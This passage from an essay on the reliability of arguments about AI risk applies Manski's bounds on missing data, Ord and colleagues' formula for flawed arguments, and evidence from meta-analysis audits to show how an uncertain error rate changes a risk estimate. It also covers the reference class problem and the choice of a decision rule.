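| Equally likely to be wrong | 30% |
| At least as likely to be wrong | 30% to 93% |

It is fairly clear which group has the higher rate for a virus, but not for a forum, because critics pick both posts that look wrong and posts by well-known authors, who may be more careful than the rest.

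Researchers with missing data usually assume that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, which here gives 30%. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely believable unless something like a lottery decided which cases to observe. A random audit meets that condition, but a collection of critics' findings doesn't. In general, Manski says, stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

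Comparing groups can also narrow the range. Suppose a different forum offers prizes for criticism in one year but not in the next, and authors publish 500 arguments in each year. In the prize year, readers check 300 and find 75 wrong, so the error rate is between 15% and 55%. In the other year, they check 100 and find 60 wrong, so the rate is between 12% and 92%. If the error rate is the same in both years, it must lie in both ranges, so it is between 15% and 55%. Pooling the two years without that assumption would give 13.5% to 73.5%. The assumption would fail if the prizes made authors more careful.

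### From the error rate to the risk

The formula that Ord and colleagues used for flawed arguments splits a probability in the same way as Manski's calculation, and the missing part is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is unsound. Suppose an argument on the forum puts the risk of a catastrophe at 5%, so P(X|A) is 5%, and the reader uses the forum's error rate as P(not A). The overall risk is then

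P(X) = 5% × (1 − error rate) + P(X|not A) × error rate

| Error rate | Risk if P(X\|not A) is 20% | Risk if P(X\|not A) is 5% | Risk if P(X\|not A) is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.5% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 16.5% | 7.5% | 5% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 9.5% | 5% | 3.8% |
| 93% | 19% | 5% | 1.3% |

The error rate determines how far the estimate moves towards P(X|not A), but not whether it rises or falls. A reader who would put the risk at 20% without the argument should raise the 5% estimate, and one who would put it at 1% should lower it. A reader who makes no assumption about either quantity can conclude only that the risk is between about 0.4% and 93%.

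P(X|not A) is the probability of a claim if the argument for it is flawed. According to the LessWrong post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, it should move back towards what the reader believed before hearing the argument. In the post's example, an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. A reader who knows nothing else about the election should settle well below that figure, because if the model is wrong, their estimate returns to near 50%. The possibility of a flaw doesn't change an estimate that one of a billion lottery players has a one in a billion chance of winning. That was already the starting estimate, and if the lottery is rigged, there is no reason to think it is rigged for that player.

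People disagree about the starting point for AI risk. A reader who regards human extinction as a very unusual event may begin well below 1%, while a reader who thinks that building machines more capable than people is dangerous by default may begin above 20%. The two could accept the same argument and the same error rate and still adjust in opposite directions.

Other people's forecasts don't settle what value to use for P(X|not A). In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. With an error rate of 30%, using 0.38%, 3% or 12% as P(X|not A) changes the original 5% to 3.6%, 4.4% or 7.1%. The forecasters had also spent months debating AI risk,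 so their estimates aren't what someone would believe without the arguments.

### From an error to a failed argument

All 30 errors in the example changed a conclusion. An audit that counts every error will find many more, most of which won't matter much. Researchers in medicine and psychology have redone meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies into one figure, and their work gives some evidence of the gap between the two counts.

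*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a check of 42 medical reviews. Half contained errors, and every error changed a summary result, but none changed a review's conclusions. *Reproducibility of individual effect sizes in meta-analyses in psychology* covers 500 results taken from the studies in 33 meta-analyses. The researchers failed to reproduce almost half of them from the information given. When they substituted their recalculated values, no pooled result gained or lost statistical significance.

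Other checks have found more serious problems. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* could not fully replicate half of the meta-analyses it checked, though none differed meaningfully. When it applied its definitions to three earlier studies, the shares with a meaningful difference were 0%, less than 10% and 25%. *A Verification Report of Three Meta‐Analyses in Transcranial Direct‐Current Stimulation—Motor Learning Research* cites a study by Ford and colleagues in which four of eight pooled results lost their statistical significance.

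Meta-analyses may be unusually robust to errors because they average many results. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* examined 4,095 meta-analyses that included trials later retracted. In the median meta-analysis, about a sixth of the trials had been retracted, so most of the evidence usually remained, but in 5% every trial had been retracted.

Many AI risk arguments multiply probabilities, so mistakenly doubling one of them doubles the product. A meta-analysis averages results, and mistakenly doubling one of six equal results raises their average by only a sixth. Errors in a chain of premises should therefore change the conclusion more often than errors in a meta-analysis do.

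An argument can also survive a broken step if it has other support. Ord and colleagues give the example of a safety analysis of black holes at the LHC, whose conclusion fails only if all three of its arguments fail. The analysis argued first that any black holes would quickly decay, and second that any that didn't decay would probably keep an electric charge. Third, if stable, neutral black holes could exist, cosmic rays would already have produced them inside white dwarfs and neutron stars. Any that could destroy the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe.

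Backup arguments help most when they are independent. If each of two independent arguments has a 30% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 9%. But suppose both rely on the same premise, which has a 20% chance of being false, and other weaknesses bring each argument's total chance of failing to 30%. If those other weaknesses are independent, the chance that both fail is about 21%. Two arguments for AI risk that both assume a system will pursue a single fixed goal therefore back each other up much less than two independent arguments would.

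Suppose an audit of 100 posts finds errors in 60. In 20 of those, the error affects a claim the argument depends on, but in 8 of the 20 the author has another argument that still supports the conclusion. That leaves 12 posts with unsupported conclusions, so P(not A) is 12%. If a post from this group puts the risk at 5%, and P(X|not A) is 20%, the overall risk is 6.8%. Mistakenly using the 60% rate for all errors as P(not A) would give 14%.

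The larger figure is wrong because its two inputs use different definitions of a flawed argument. Of the 60 posts with an error, 48 still support their conclusion, so the risk estimate for those should stay near 5%. It returns to 20% only for the other 12. The average over all 60 is 8%, and putting 60% and 8% into the formula gives 6.8% again. An auditor can define a flawed argument strictly or loosely, but must use the same definition when estimating P(X|not A).

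### Which arguments count as similar

An average over the forum may also be the wrong rate for a particular argument. Suppose a reader wants to judge an experienced researcher's forecast, which has published code and relies on a numerical model. An audit finds that 30% of all arguments on the forum fail, compared with 45% of those that rely on a numerical model and 15% of those by experienced researchers. The forecast belongs to all three groups. If P(X|A) is 5% and P(X|not A) is 20%, the overall risk is 9.5%, 11.8% or 7.3%, depending on which group's failure rate the reader uses.

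Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is an obvious difficulty for anyone who defines probability as the frequency of an event within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also arises for versions of the other main theories of probability, including the theory that probabilities are degrees of belief. A reader who calls the 30% a personal judgement therefore still needs a reason to base it on one class rather than another.

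The narrowest class that fits, such as numerical forecasts by experienced researchers who publish their code, may contain only three cases on the forum. If one of them failed, the auditor could learn very little from the 33% rate. A slightly broader class provides more cases, but the auditor has to decide which differences to ignore.

The reference class problem is less serious for someone judging many arguments at once. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem across many predictions, though they can't solve it for a single case. A funder who reads all 1,000 arguments could use a well-measured error rate of 30% to predict that about 300 will fail. Someone deciding whether to believe one famous argument needs to know how it differs from the rest, and reading it closely may be more useful than refining the error rate.

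### Whether to use a rough rate anyway

Alexander (2013) argues in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* that imperfect information is better than none, which supports using a rough rate. His example is a guess that a new kind of computer has a 5% chance of breaking down in a given month. Even if the real chance is 20%, the guess is more useful than refusing to name a number, because it reflects that computers usually don't break. He also thinks arithmetic with invented numbers often beats intuition, which can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But he would keep intuition as a check, since such arithmetic can lead people to absurd conclusions.

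His defence is weaker for the forum's error rate, which could be anywhere from 3% to 93%. The ends of that range differ by a factor of 31, while his bad guess was wrong by a factor of four. A reader who picks a number from the middle of the range learns little from the record, because the number mostly reflects what they already thought about the unchecked arguments.

People may still have to choose a number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on AI risk, points out that risk management often relies on imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement. It says there is no alternative when people must choose and doing nothing is one of the options. A government deciding whether to regulate AI is in that position, and any decision it makes will depend on some view of how reliable the risk arguments are.

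The lower end of the range is also useful without any guess about the unchecked arguments. If at least 3% of the forum's arguments fail, a typical one can't justify extreme confidence by itself. If an argument there puts a risk at one in a million and a reader would otherwise have said 1%, the chance of a flaw alone adds 3% × 1%, or 0.03%, to the reader's estimate, which is 300 times the argument's figure. A reader who starts at 20% and reads an argument for a 99.9% chance of catastrophe should end up at about 97.5%. Critics of overconfidence on either side can therefore use an incomplete record if the 30 errors are real and the argument is typical.

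Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object that a probability can look like the result of a sound method when it is only a guess, and that governments owe people a justification for costly policies. They don't object to forecasting as research or as a help to private decision makers. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that an overall estimate of risk must allow for errors in the first assessment. They call this reasonable, but say anyone who follows it ends up with a guess, because a model can't be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were.

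An audit answers the first half of that reply. It estimates how often arguments fail by examining other arguments, so it doesn't depend on the model in question. Past arguments about AI risk can be counted, even though there are no past cases of human extinction. The audit doesn't answer the second half, because it provides no information about P(X|not A).

Guessing the detection probabilities makes the problem worse. In the earlier example of ten famous posts and 990 obscure ones, three guesses about how often obscure posts get checked gave error rates of 15.5%, 30.5% and 60.5%. If P(X|A) is 5% and P(X|not A) is 20%, the overall risk is 7.3%, 9.6% or 14.1%, respectively. Publishing only the 9.6% hides the guess that produced it. Manski calls such unwarranted precision "incredible certitude", and blames it partly on a scientific community that rewards strong findings and a public that wants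 simple answers.

Manski would publish the range instead, though he reports that the statistician William Cochran, who had helped propose a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, later judged the resulting error figures too large to be useful. *Instrumental Variables* (2014), a review of methods for estimating cause and effect, calls Manski's approach principled but warns that researchers who report only the bounds can leave out relevant information. For example, two forums could both have a range of 3% to 93%, but on one all 30 errors might be in forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, while on the other they might be spread over every topic. A reader of such forecasts would want to know which forum they were on. Auditors should therefore publish the range together with what they found among the checked arguments.

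A decision is sometimes possible even when the range of risks is wide. Manski recommends minimax regret, a rule for choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option is smallest. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that costs 20, making it worthwhile if the risk is above 5%. The risks calculated for the forum's argument run from 1.3% to 19%. Taking the precaution wastes about 0.7 units if the risk is 1.3%, while skipping it loses about 2.8 units if the risk is 19%. A reader following the rule would therefore take the precaution, without having to choose an error rate. But the 19% depends on setting P(X|not A) at 20%. A reader who is confident that P(X|not A) is only 1% gets a risk between 1.3% and 4.9%, and should skip the precaution whatever the error rate is.
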